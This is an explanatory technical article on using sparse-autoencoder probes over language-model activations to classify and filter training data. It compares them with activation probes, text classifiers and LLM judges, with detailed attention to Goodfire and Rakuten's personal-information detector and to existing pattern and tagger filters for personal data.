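# Sparse-autoencoder probes as classifiers for filtering and labelling training data

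## What is a sparse-autoencoder probe, and how does it turn text into a label?

Developers train large language models on billions of documents, most of which come from the web. They want to leave out, or at least mark, some of that text, such as private addresses, abuse, and instructions for growing a pathogen. Nobody can read that many documents, so developers use a classifier, a program that takes in a piece of text and returns a label. A sparse-autoencoder probe is one such classifier. It runs the text through an existing language model and rewrites the model's internal activations as a short list of active units, many of which correspond to a concept a person can name. It then computes the label from that list.

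The main reason to sort data before training, and not only repair the model afterwards, is that a capability is hard to remove once the model has learned it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that an adversary can often get round later safeguards with a well-chosen prompt or a little further training. They removed medical text from a corpus, word by word, as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. A developer can keep a flagged word as context but drop it from the training loss, so that the model is not trained to predict it, or can replace the word with a placeholder. Coarser options are to delete or tag the whole document.

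Four kinds of classifier can supply the labels. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's raw activations as input. An SAE probe passes those activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE) before classifying them. A trained text classifier learns from labelled examples to predict the label directly from the text. Common choices are DeBERTa, a compact language model that is fine-tuned for the task, and fastText, a simpler model that uses words and word fragments. An LLM judge is a language model that receives a question in plain words ("does this text contain a private address?") and answers in words. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, a 2025 report by an interpretability company and a Japanese internet group, compares all four on the task of finding personal information in users' messages to an AI agent. Those messages are not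 a training corpus, but the same set-up can be used on one. Both kinds of probe in the report use the same layer of the same language model, and differ only in the SAE step.

### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the open model from Meta that Goodfire used, each activation has 4,096 entries. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the activation for "Park" in "14 Park Road" differs from the one for "Park" in "Park the car here".

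Usually, no single one of those 4,096 numbers stands for "part of a street address". *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) starts from two hypotheses that would explain this. The first is that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, which usually involves many of the numbers at once. The second is that a model fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. If both hold, the concepts can be found in the activations, but not by looking at the numbers one at a time.

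The language model that supplies the activations need not be the one the developer is training. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, call it the reader model. Because they want to learn about the data rather than the model, they can use one reader model and one SAE for text from any source. Developers can use an existing model and SAE, which makes the method more practical. Google's Gemma Scope provides SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs with 32,000 to 128,000 latents for every layer of seven Qwen models.

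### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder maps an activation $x$ to a much longer vector $z$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. ReLU turns every negative value into zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent (often called a "feature"), which is active, or fires, when it is above zero. Column $i$ of the decoder matrix is the direction that latent $i$ contributes, so the rebuilt activation is a sum of directions, each weighted by its latent's value.

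Nothing so far obliges a latent to mean anything. The network could spread its information over all the latents and rebuild the activation perfectly well. Hence a second term in the training loss, here in the form that Templeton and colleagues use:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\,\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}\rVert$$

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction, and the right-hand term, the L1 penalty, penalises activity. The L1 penalty includes the length of the decoder column because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by keeping every $z_i$ tiny and making the columns long. Templeton and colleagues used this loss to train three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The largest had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

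The penalty is meant to set small latents to zero, but it also shrinks large ones. Suppose a single latent has a decoder column of length 1 and would need the value $a$ for perfect reconstruction. Minimising $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$ gives $z = a-\lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a latent that should be 0.4 becomes zero, and one that should be 4.0 becomes 3.5.

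Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty altogether and keeping only the $k$ largest latents:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$$

The developer now chooses the number of active latents, which is 50 or 100 in Qwen-Scope. Every token gets the same number, whether it is a comma or a chemical name. To let the number vary between tokens, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ activations during training. This rule would work poorly for labelling, because the active latents for one text would depend on which other texts were in its batch. After training, they replace it with a fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest positive values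 in a number of batches. Goodfire's SAE is a variant of this design that returns to a top-k rule for labelling, applied to one sequence of tokens at a time.

Once the SAE is trained, classification needs only the encoder, and Goodfire ignores the decoder. Reconstruction error still matters, because an SAE probe can't use information that the SAE fails to capture. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs account for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. An activation probe on the same layer also has access to the rest.

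### How a latent gets its description

A trained SAE has latents that are numbered but not named. To name a latent, researchers usually run a large body of text through the reader model, collect the passages that activate the latent, and ask a language model what those passages have in common (summarised in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, 2025). Jiang and colleagues show the language model ten phrases that activate the latent and ten that do not, and get back a label such as "mentions of dogs". They do this once per latent and keep the labels fixed for that SAE.

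The description of a latent depends on which passages are shown. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses the passages with the highest activations plus a sample weighted towards high ones, with the activating tokens in brackets. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, draw passages from the whole range, including some on which the latent does not activate, and ask for a description of at most twenty words. Weak activations are worth including because they can cover more topics than strong ones. Templeton and colleagues, for example, describe a latent whose strongest activations are nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones include other San Francisco landmarks. A description written only from the top examples would miss those landmarks, and a classifier that counts any activation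 above zero would then flag text that the description does not cover.

Descriptions vary a good deal in quality, so they need to be checked, and the same technique can be reversed to do this. In simulation scoring, a language model is given only the description and predicts how active the latent will be on each token of a new text. The accuracy of its predictions measures the quality of the description. SAEBench uses a version that takes less compute, in which a second language model is given fourteen passages (two with top activations, two from the weighted sample, ten random) and picks those that should activate the latent. Dugan and colleagues have the language model sort fifty documents into bands from inactive to very active, then compute the rank correlation between the predicted and true bands. The stricter version of their classifier uses only latents with a correlation of at least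 0.7, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

Published sets of descriptions can also be incomplete. Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521 of the 65,536 latents in an SAE from Goodfire. They suggest that the rest may be missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features. A developer looking for hazardous text would need those features.

### Training a classifier on the latents

One way to turn latents into a label is to train a simple classifier head on them. This requires labelled examples of texts with and without the property. The developer runs these texts through the reader model and the SAE encoder, then fits the classifier head to the resulting latent activations. Training does not change the reader model or the SAE.

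Logistic regression is the most common head. It gives each latent a weight, adds up weight times activation, adds a constant (the bias), and squeezes the sum into a probability. Here is an invented example with three latents, on a line from an online directory:

| Latent | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| street address | 3.2 | 1.1 | 3.52 |
| postal code | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.60 |
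| business listing | 4.0 | −0.9 | −3.60 |
| bias | | | −2.00 |

The score is the sum of the last column, $s = -0.48$, and the probability that the line contains a private address is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.48}} \approx 0.38$$

A developer who flags everything with a probability above 0.5 would not flag this line. If the same street and postal code appeared on a page with no sign of a company, the business-listing latent would be absent, and the score would rise to 3.12 and the probability to about 0.96. The table also explains the decision. An activation probe with a logistic head computes the same kind of sum, but over 4,096 unnamed numbers.

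An SAE has tens of thousands of latents, and most are irrelevant to any given task. An L1 penalty on the classifier's weights, the same device that makes the SAE sparse, drives most of those weights to zero. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, uses such a classifier to detect prompts about biological weapons, and Dugan and colleagues use one to detect AI-written text. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses logistic regression to detect toxic language, harmful prompts and jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's restrictions). Gao and colleagues fit a logistic regression to one latent at a time and keep whichever does best, to check whether an SAE has found a given concept.

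Other heads can use combinations of latents that a weighted sum cannot. A decision tree checks a series of conditions, each of which is whether one latent is above some threshold. Bricken and colleagues show a two-level tree whose three latents are active on mentions of dangerous pathogens, on how to aerosolise something, and on how to keep a pathogen viable. A person can understand the whole tree at a glance, but their trees classified less well than their logistic regressions. A random forest averages many trees and loses most of this legibility. Goodfire tried logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost (another method that combines trees) and chose a random forest for its SAE probe. Goodfire had no real labelled data because real personal information was too sensitive to train on, so it used examples written by a language model.

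### Choosing latents by what they describe

The alternative uses no trained head. A person or, more often, a language model picks the latents whose descriptions fit the property, and the probe flags a text when the chosen latents fire. Jiang and colleagues turn each latent into a yes-or-no label for a document this way, which yields thousands of labels from one pass over the text. Rathi and Radford pick latents with medical descriptions and mark a token, plus some of its neighbours, when at least two of those latents are strongly active.

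A handful of labelled examples can help to choose latents. Alongside a procedure that relies on latent descriptions, Qwen-Scope describes a contrastive one that runs texts with and without the property through the SAE, compares each latent's average activation on the two sets, and keeps the latents with the largest gaps. This procedure comes from work on steering a model's output, but it works equally well for finding latents to classify with. Qwen-Scope also builds a rule-based classifier for toxic text from selected latents.

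A rule that flags any text on which the street-address latent fires needs no labelled examples, but it wrongly flags the business address in the directory line. Somebody would have to think of adding an exception for business listings. Logistic regression fits the negative weight automatically, provided that the labelled examples include enough business addresses. It will just as readily fit a weight to anything else that happens to correlate with the label in those examples, relevant or not. The choice between the two therefore depends mostly on how good the labelled data are, and there are often no token-level labels.

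### Layer, dictionary size and training text

Both methods leave the same design choices open, and the published systems differ considerably in those choices. Only one of the six systems below labels text for a pretraining corpus.

| Work | Text under test | Reader model and layer | From tokens to output | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | prompts about bioweapons | an 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | max-pooling or last token | logistic regression, decision tree |
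| Gallifant and colleagues | toxic text, harmful prompts, jailbreaks | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, early, middle and late layers | sum over tokens, then yes or no per latent | logistic regression |
| Goodfire | user messages with personal information | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 | one label per token | random forest |
| Jiang and colleagues | model outputs and other datasets | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 50 | max-pooling, then yes or no per latent | none |
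| Rathi and Radford | medical text in a pretraining corpus | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | one label per token | rule on chosen latents |
| Dugan and colleagues | AI-written text | Gemma 2 2B, layers 7, 13, 17 and 22 | max-pooling | logistic regression |

A model's early layers represent text in terms close to the words themselves, and its last layers specialise in predicting the next token. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there, and Gallifant and colleagues got slightly higher F1 scores from middle layers than from early or late ones. But Rathi and Radford found better latents in later layers. They suspect that a model separates medicine from the rest of biology only late in its computation. This is plausible, and would mean that the best layer depends on how fine a distinction the filter has to make. Dugan and colleagues avoid choosing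 a single layer by joining the latents of four layers into one vector.

Choosing the dictionary size, or number of latents, involves a trade-off. Templeton and colleagues report that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary has to be before some latent represents it. Hazardous material is rare, which favours a large dictionary. But a larger dictionary also splits one broad concept into many narrow latents, which is called feature splitting. Rathi and Radford give the example of Gemma 2 9B, where one latent covers health and medical information in general and another covers research data about a single drug, Galafold. When there are few labelled examples, they may activate only some of these narrow latents, leaving the head with no examples of the others. Goodfire's SAE had only eight times as many latents as the activation has entries, while most earlier work on such probes used 32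 times as many. Goodfire lists this difference among the possible reasons why its SAE probes beat its activation probes when most earlier studies had found no such advantage, but it did not isolate the effect.

A large dictionary has fewer usable latents than its stated size, because some never activate after training. In Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, these dead latents made up about 2% of the smallest dictionary, which had a million latents, and 65% of the largest. Gao and colleagues kept the share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents by initializing the encoder differently and adding a loss term that brings dead latents back into use.

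The SAE's training text also matters. When Bricken and colleagues increased the share of biology in it, the resulting latents made a better bioweapons classifier on all their test sets except the one written by humans. They also found that formatting has to match. The texts for the SAE and the classifier need human and assistant markers if the reader model was trained on conversations with those markers, and should have none otherwise. For web documents, this favours a reader model trained only on plain text, with an SAE trained on the same kind of text.

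### From many tokens to one document

An SAE produces one set of latents per token. To label a whole document, the developer has to combine these sets into one vector, a step called pooling. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes the three common options and what each one loses. Mean pooling averages over all tokens, which dilutes a signal that appears on only a few. Max-pooling keeps the highest value of each latent, which preserves brief signals, including mistaken ones. Last-token pooling uses only the final position because it is the only one with access to the whole document.

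Suppose a document has 500 tokens, and the street-address latent is 3.2 on five of them and zero on the rest. The maximum is 3.2, but the mean is 0.032, which is hard to tell from noise. Max-pooling therefore looks like the natural choice for content that takes up one line of a long page, such as an address or a recipe for a toxin. Most of the document-level systems in the table use it or have tried it.

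Longer documents collect more false alarms because a latent has more chances to fire by mistake. If it does so on one token in 10,000, and the mistakes are independent, the probability that it fires by mistake at least once in a 2,000-token document is $1 - 0.9999^{2000}$, or about 18%. Requiring a minimum activation well above zero helps, as does splitting documents into equal-sized pieces.

No pooling method was best in every experiment. On sentences about companies' environmental, social and governance records, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* finds last-token pooling best for the environmental task, which is the easiest, and max-pooling best for the social and governance tasks. Bricken and colleagues found max-pooling best on prompts written by a language model and last-token pooling best on those written by humans. They were not sure why, but one of their guesses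 is that max-pooling gives the classifier about a hundred times as many active latents per prompt as last-token pooling does, and so more chances to fit quirks of the synthetic text. *Follow the Features* (2026), which uses latents to select examples for instruction tuning, compares last-token with mean pooling and finds almost no difference. The tuned model scored 2.24% against 1.96% on one benchmark and 31.50% against 31.46% on the other.

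*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), on detecting false statements in model output, compares pooling rules in twelve settings. On raw activations, max-pooling did worse than mean pooling in nine of them, but it won in all twelve when a small network first transformed each token's activation into learned features. The maximum of a raw coordinate means little, but if a feature tracks a pattern, its maximum shows whether that pattern occurred anywhere in the text. An SAE encoder also transforms each token's activation before pooling, so the result ought to carry over to SAE latents, though that network learned its features for the task and an SAE does not.

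Gallifant and colleagues instead sum each latent's activation over all tokens, then replace the sum with 1 if it exceeds 1 and with 0 otherwise. This did about as well as keeping only the strongest latents of each token and needed less computation. It also makes the classifier's input easy to read, since each concept is marked as either present in the document or absent.

### One label per token

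Pooling is unnecessary when the classifier labels each token separately. Goodfire's probe assigns every token to one of five classes: personal name, address, phone number, email, or none of these. The developer can then blank out an address and keep the rest of the message. Rathi and Radford argue for filtering corpora by token too, because unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, and removing them by deleting whole documents discards a lot of good text.

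Many collections of labelled documents exist, and a language model can produce more, but hardly anyone has labelled text word by word. An SAE can help here in a way that a document-level classifier can't, because its latents are already token-level and come with descriptions.

The probes also can't use later text when they label a token, because an ordinary language model computes the activation at each token only from that token and the ones before it. If a text opens with the word "virus", the activation at that word can't show whether the text is about virology or computer security. This matters less for labelling whole documents, because later tokens will resolve the ambiguity. Rathi and Radford consider it a serious handicap for token-level labels, and the classifier they eventually run over their corpus uses context from both sides of a token.

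### How to score a filter, and why rare content is hard

Four measures recur in the literature on these classifiers. Precision is the share of flagged items that really have the property. Recall is the share of items with the property that the classifier flags. A developer can always trade one for the other by moving the threshold: flag everything above a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.5, and recall goes up while precision normally goes down. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

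$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which is low whenever either of them is low. AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the classifier gives a random item with the property a higher score than a random item without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

These numbers can look excellent and still describe a filter that is mostly wrong when it raises a flag. Suppose that 0.1% of documents are hazardous, and that a classifier has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it flags 1% of harmless documents. Out of a million documents, 1,000 are hazardous and it catches 950. It also flags 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990. Precision is then

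$$\frac{950}{950+9{,}990} \approx 0.087,$$

or about 9%. Ten of every eleven flags are false. Yet on a test set with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless documents, the same classifier would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.97. In the corpus its F1 is 0.16. Its AUC is the same in both places, because AUC takes no account of how common the property is. To reach a precision of even one half in the corpus, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a tenth of what it was.

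The probabilities need the same correction. A logistic regression trained on equal numbers of both classes has that balance built into its bias. If one document in a thousand contains a private address, and each class otherwise looks the same in the corpus as in the training set, the correction is to add $\ln(1/999) \approx -6.9$ to every score. The invented text that scored 3.12, with no business listing, goes from a probability of 0.96 to about 0.02. It still ranks above almost everything else in the corpus, but the developer would have to set the threshold far below 0.5 to catch it.

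How much low precision matters depends on what happens to the flagged documents. If people review each one, ten wasted readings for every useful one may be too many. If the developer deletes them all, the loss is only about 1% of the corpus, but the false positives are not spread evenly. A filter for medical text wrongly flags biology far more often than poetry, which is why Rathi and Radford measure the harm their filters do on biology papers as well as on general text.

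## How well do these probes find personal information?

The best-documented practical use of an SAE probe is detecting personal information. In October 2025, Goodfire described a probe it had built with Rakuten, which now runs it on the messages users send to its AI agents. Goodfire calls this the first known enterprise use of SAEs as a guardrail, a check that runs alongside a deployed language model. The probe looks for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese so that Rakuten can remove them before processing the messages further. The purpose was to keep these details from reaching outside model providers, according to Goodfire's customer story, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*.

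Rakuten wanted to check every message, so the detector had to be cheap to run. Recall mattered more than precision, because a missed address exposes personal information, whereas a false alarm only removes a harmless phrase. Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's messages while building the probe, so a probe trained on synthetic examples had to work on real messages.

### How Goodfire built and tested the probe

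Goodfire trained its own 32,768-latent SAE on layer 12 of its reader model, Llama 3.1 8B, using web text from the FineWeb corpus and the Japanese part of the OpenWebText corpus. The reader model processes messages in chunks of at most 128 tokens, and in the tests neighbouring chunks overlapped by 32 tokens. Short chunks help because activations grow in magnitude as the context gets longer, so a probe fitted to short examples can misclassify tokens deep inside a long message.

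Goodfire chose a random forest for its SAE probe, but XGBoost worked better on raw activations. Goodfire tested both classifiers on raw activations so that it could compare them with SAE latents under the same classifier. It also tested a DeBERTa model fine-tuned for the task and two attention probes, one trained on raw activations and the other on SAE latents. Attention probes are small networks that learn how much weight to give to different tokens. All of these models were trained only on synthetic data.

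The scores count whole entities, such as a full address, and use two rules to decide whether a method has found one. For an address of ten tokens, exact match requires the method to mark precisely those ten, so a probe that also marks the comma after the address fails, even though it has hidden everything private. Partial match requires it to mark at least five of the ten, in any of the four classes, so a probe can pass by marking only the last five, which may leave the house number and street readable. A developer who wants to remove addresses would rather know how many are covered completely and how much harmless text is removed with them, and neither rule measures that directly.

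### From synthetic messages to real ones

Goodfire tested the probes on three sets of messages. The first resembled the training data. The second added synthetic messages that were closer to production in format and in how often each class occurred. The third came from Rakuten's real traffic, which is more varied in format and length and has a different mix of personal information.

The SAE probes lost considerably less recall than the activation probes when they were moved to real messages. The attention probes did better than the activation probes but worse than the SAE probes, even after Goodfire had tried many settings and several architectures. One of the attention probes also took SAE latents as input, so the SAE step can't fully explain the difference. The SAE probes' simpler head seems to have helped too.

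DeBERTa did as well as the SAE probe on exact match and better on partial match. Every exact match is also a partial match, so DeBERTa's extra hits must be entities that it located without getting the boundaries right. For removing text, a rough hit is much more useful than a miss, since a developer can widen the deleted span by a few tokens. In Goodfire's results, the SAE probe was the best of the probes, but DeBERTa, a trained text classifier many times smaller than the reader model, was at least as good.

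Goodfire argues for using the probe anyway because it makes new labels easier to add later. To detect a new kind of content, the owner of a fine-tuned classifier must either train it further and check that it hasn't become worse at its old tasks, or run a second model beside it. A second probe can use activations that the reader model has already computed, and adding it doesn't change the first probe. This is a good reason for a company with dozens of rules to enforce, but a weak one for a developer who only wants to remove addresses.

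When Goodfire prompted Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal information, it reached an F1 of 51%, while the SAE probe on the same model's activations reached 96%, the largest gap in the report. The activations evidently contain information that the model doesn't use when prompted. But the comparison is between a trained method and an untrained one, and Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning can also get the model to use this information. Some of the prompted model's errors may also have come from misreporting entities, since a model that answers in text has to reproduce each one exactly. Larger prompted models did about as well as the probe, at 10 to 500 times the cost.

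These two F1 scores are the only accuracy figures Goodfire gives in its text. It presents the other results as charts, so readers can see which method did best but can only estimate the margin. Goodfire also sells the technology behind the probe, its interpretability platform Ember. In the customer story, it claims "best-in-class recall", which is hard to reconcile with DeBERTa's lead on partial match. Rakuten employees co-wrote the research report, which makes it somewhat more credible, but outsiders can't repeat the test because the messages are confidential.

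### Language and label errors

On synthetic test data, Goodfire's SAE probes beat activation probes in Japanese and in the mixed-language setting, but not when all the data were in English. Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support Japanese, so its raw activations may be a poorer starting point in that language. The difference may not be due to language alone, though, because for Japanese Goodfire used the instruction-tuned version of Llama, a slightly different SAE design and four times as many latents per activation entry. Goodfire also ran this comparison only on text like the training data, so an English SAE probe might still have done better than an activation probe on real messages. Even so, a developer with a mostly English corpus has less reason to expect a gain from the SAE step than the headline result suggests.

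Goodfire also corrupted between 1% and 50% of the training labels to test how well the probes tolerated errors. SAE probes generally did better than activation probes, this time in English too. To create the errors, Goodfire gave random private tokens a different private class, such as labelling part of an address as a phone number. It never labelled a private token as harmless. Confusing an address with a phone number doesn't matter to a developer who plans to delete every private token.

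A more damaging fault of labels written by language models is that they omit entities. In *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, Graehl (2026) used several language models to annotate training text and found that one open model, Gemma 4 31B, reached only about 80% of the coverage of a stronger commercial model. When the classifier ignored the tokens that Gemma had left unmarked instead of treating them as harmless, its character-level recall rose by 2.8 points. Goodfire's experiment does not show whether SAE probes tolerate such omissions better than activation probes do.

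### Does one latent stand for one kind of private detail?

Goodfire says that the latents its probe relies on are very interpretable, but has not published them. In an independent study, *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that match 24 kinds of private detail, including first names, streets, passport numbers and usernames. They used PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic dataset with a label for every word. For each kind, they found the single latent that best separates text with that detail from text without it, using one threshold. In an ordinary SAE on Llama 3 8B, this latent was right only 71% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

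They then removed the best latent and looked for the next best. Accuracy fell by only about 1.5 points, so the second latent was nearly as informative as the first. Each concept was spread over many latents, none of which captured it well. For phone numbers, IP addresses and usernames, it took more than 750 latents to match one purpose-built latent.

That purpose-built latent comes from their own design, the guided SAE. It reserves one latent for each labelled concept and adds a second term to the training loss:

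$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}} - \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\big[\,y_i \log z_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-z_i)\,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}$ is the reconstruction error, $c$ is the number of labelled concepts, $y_i$ is 1 if concept $i$ is present and 0 if not, and $z_i$ is the value of the latent reserved for concept $i$. A sigmoid keeps $z_i$ between 0 and 1. The second term is large whenever a reserved latent disagrees with its label. With this term, the best single latent was right 91% of the time, and removing the term lowered accuracy by almost 20 points. In every case the best latent was the one that Härle and colleagues had reserved for the concept.

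The improvement from 71% to 91% is not very surprising, because the guided SAE effectively has an activation probe built into it for each concept. Each reserved latent is a weighted sum of the raw activation, passed through a sigmoid and fitted to labels, which makes it almost identical to a logistic activation probe, and it needs the same labels. The ordinary SAE was also a weak baseline. It kept 2,048 latents active per token, against 50 or 100 in Qwen-Scope, and with so many active at once there is little pressure for any of them to specialise.

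Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) found a similar spread in *PrivacyScalpel*, where they tried to stop a language model from revealing memorised email addresses. Their results therefore concern what a model writes, not how well a probe classifies text. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on the public Enron email collection and used 13,200 prompts to try to extract addresses. The model gave the right address in 5.15% of cases. Setting the 100 SAE latents most active on email addresses to zero while the model was writing reduced this rate to 3.72%. Zeroing 1,000 latents reduced it to 0.03%, with hardly any loss on general question-answering tests. Zeroing 1,000 of the model's raw activation entries reduced it only to 2.83%.

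So the SAE separated information about email addresses from other information better than the raw activations did, but still spread it across multiple latents. The figure of 1,000 probably overstates the spread. Frikha and colleagues ranked latents by how active they were on email addresses without checking whether they were just as active on other text, so many of the 1,000 may have little to do with email.

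Both results are evidence against the simplest kind of SAE probe, which flags any text that activates a single latent, such as one labelled "phone number". They fit well with Goodfire's choice of a random forest, which can combine hundreds of weak latents into a good decision. But a decision based on hundreds of latents is much harder to interpret than the three-row table in the invented directory example.

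### From messages to web documents

Some of Goodfire's lessons apply directly to a training corpus. Token-level labels are as useful there as in messages, and splitting text into short chunks makes even more sense because web pages can be thousands of tokens long.

Robustness to the change from synthetic to real text is valuable when developers can't label the real text, as with support tickets, private chat logs or medical notes. But they can use a language model to label public web pages. Graehl did this for FineWeb pages in 35 languages, along with court judgments and published clinical case reports. One batch of almost 50,000 training texts cost about $53 to annotate. A classifier trained on such labels has already seen real web text, so it faces much less of the shift that favoured the SAE probe.

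Some risk of distribution shift remains, since the web contains many kinds of document. Graehl's first classifiers learned mainly from existing human-annotated collections. They scored highly on held-out text from those collections but lost much of this accuracy on new judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, which differed in document type and annotation conventions. It is an open question whether an SAE probe would lose less accuracy under such a shift, and Goodfire's result is at least a reason to test it.

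The definition of private information carries over least well from assistant messages to web text. In a message to a shopping assistant, a name and address most likely belong to the user or someone the user knows. On the web, they may belong to a senator, a novelist or a plumbing firm. A filter that removed every name would take out most of a corpus's history and literature. The developer has to separate private people from public ones, and the evidence for this may be in a heading several hundred tokens earlier, outside a 128-token chunk. Goodfire's preference for recall over precision is also harder to defend for filtering training data, because each false alarm removes text the developer wanted to keep.

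### What developers of open corpora remove now

Regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the form of a string, are a common way to find personal information in open pretraining corpora. A pattern for email addresses might match some letters, an @ sign and a domain name. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an analysis of ten pretraining corpora, used patterns to search for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, chosen because their formats are fairly standard.

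*Dolma* (2024), a corpus of three trillion tokens, has a filter for the same three types. The filter replaces each match with a placeholder if a document contains five or fewer. It discards documents with six or more, because a page full of phone numbers and email addresses is likely to contain other personal details. In 25 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, the filter replaced matches in 0.02% of documents and discarded 0.001%.

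Newer corpora use similar methods to cover more types of personal information. *The German Commons* (2025), a corpus of 154 billion tokens of openly licensed text, combines patterns with Presidio, an open-source Microsoft tool that has its own patterns and can also run a name-recognition model. The combined filter replaces email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, credit-card numbers, bank account numbers and web addresses. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a small German language model whose developers replaced email addresses, phone numbers, bank account numbers and credit-card numbers in all its pretraining data. They chose these types because patterns detect them reliably.

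None of these three filters covers personal names or street addresses, which are two of the four classes in Rakuten's probe. The developers remove what is easy to find, but this leaves a lot of private information in the text. A name with a street address identifies somebody much more directly than an IP address does.

Tools for the smaller datasets that developers use after pretraining more often cover names. *CuratorKIT* (2026), one such tool, uses Presidio and a name recogniser from spaCy, a widely used language-processing library. It replaces each name with an invented one, which it keeps the same throughout a training example so that the text still makes sense. By default it leaves dates alone, because removing them would damage documents such as contracts.

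The alternative to patterns is a tagger, a text classifier that labels each token. OpenAI (2026) released one called Privacy Filter in April and lists preparing text for model training among its uses. It covers eight categories, including private names, private addresses, and passwords or other credentials. OpenAI first trained a small language model in the usual way, then replaced the part that predicts the next token with a classification layer and let each token draw on the 128 tokens on either side. Privacy Filter can therefore use later text when it labels a name, which a probe on an ordinary language model can't do. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million per token, far fewer than the 8 billion in Goodfire's reader model.

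### How accurate patterns and taggers are

Patterns work best on information with a regular format. *Hardening x402* (2026) tested them on the short text fields that accompany automated payments. They found nearly all email addresses, bank account numbers, card numbers and US social security numbers, with no false alarms, but only 78% of phone numbers and no names. Presidio with a spaCy name recogniser found 97% of phone numbers and 55% of names. The figure for names is low partly because such recognisers rely on surrounding grammar, which a name inside a web address lacks.

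Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, got much better results on 100 synthetic résumés. A pattern-based system caught 88.9% of the private details, and each of three systems with a name recogniser caught all of them. Both figures overstate how well the methods work, because the résumés share a single layout and the referees' names, the only details the pattern-based system missed, come from a list of five. The pattern-based system also received each applicant's name in advance, which nobody could do for a web page. Without that, it would have missed the applicants' first and last names too and caught only 600 of 900 details, or 67%.

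Taggers do better on names, but their scores depend heavily on the text. In the company's own evaluation, Privacy Filter reached an F1 of 96% on PII-Masking-300k, the synthetic collection that Härle and colleagues used. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, then ran it on 32 other test sets without further training and compared it with Presidio and with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as an LLM judge. These are his F1 scores for some of the English sets, where a method has to get the boundaries of each entity exactly right:

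| Text | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| General synthetic examples (AI4Privacy) | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.543 |
| Customer support | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.420 |
| Financial documents | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.576 |
| Medical consultations | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.702 |
| Legal questions | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.587 |

The first row comes from the publisher of PII-Masking-300k, and Privacy Filter's score is at least 0.25 lower on every other row. On the medical text, its recall was 82% but its precision was 32%, so about two of every three flags were wrong or had the wrong boundaries. Averaged over Uppala's test sets, its F1 was 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers. It was weakest on the types for which a developer would need something better than pattern matching, with an F1 of 0.49 for addresses and 0.40 for names.

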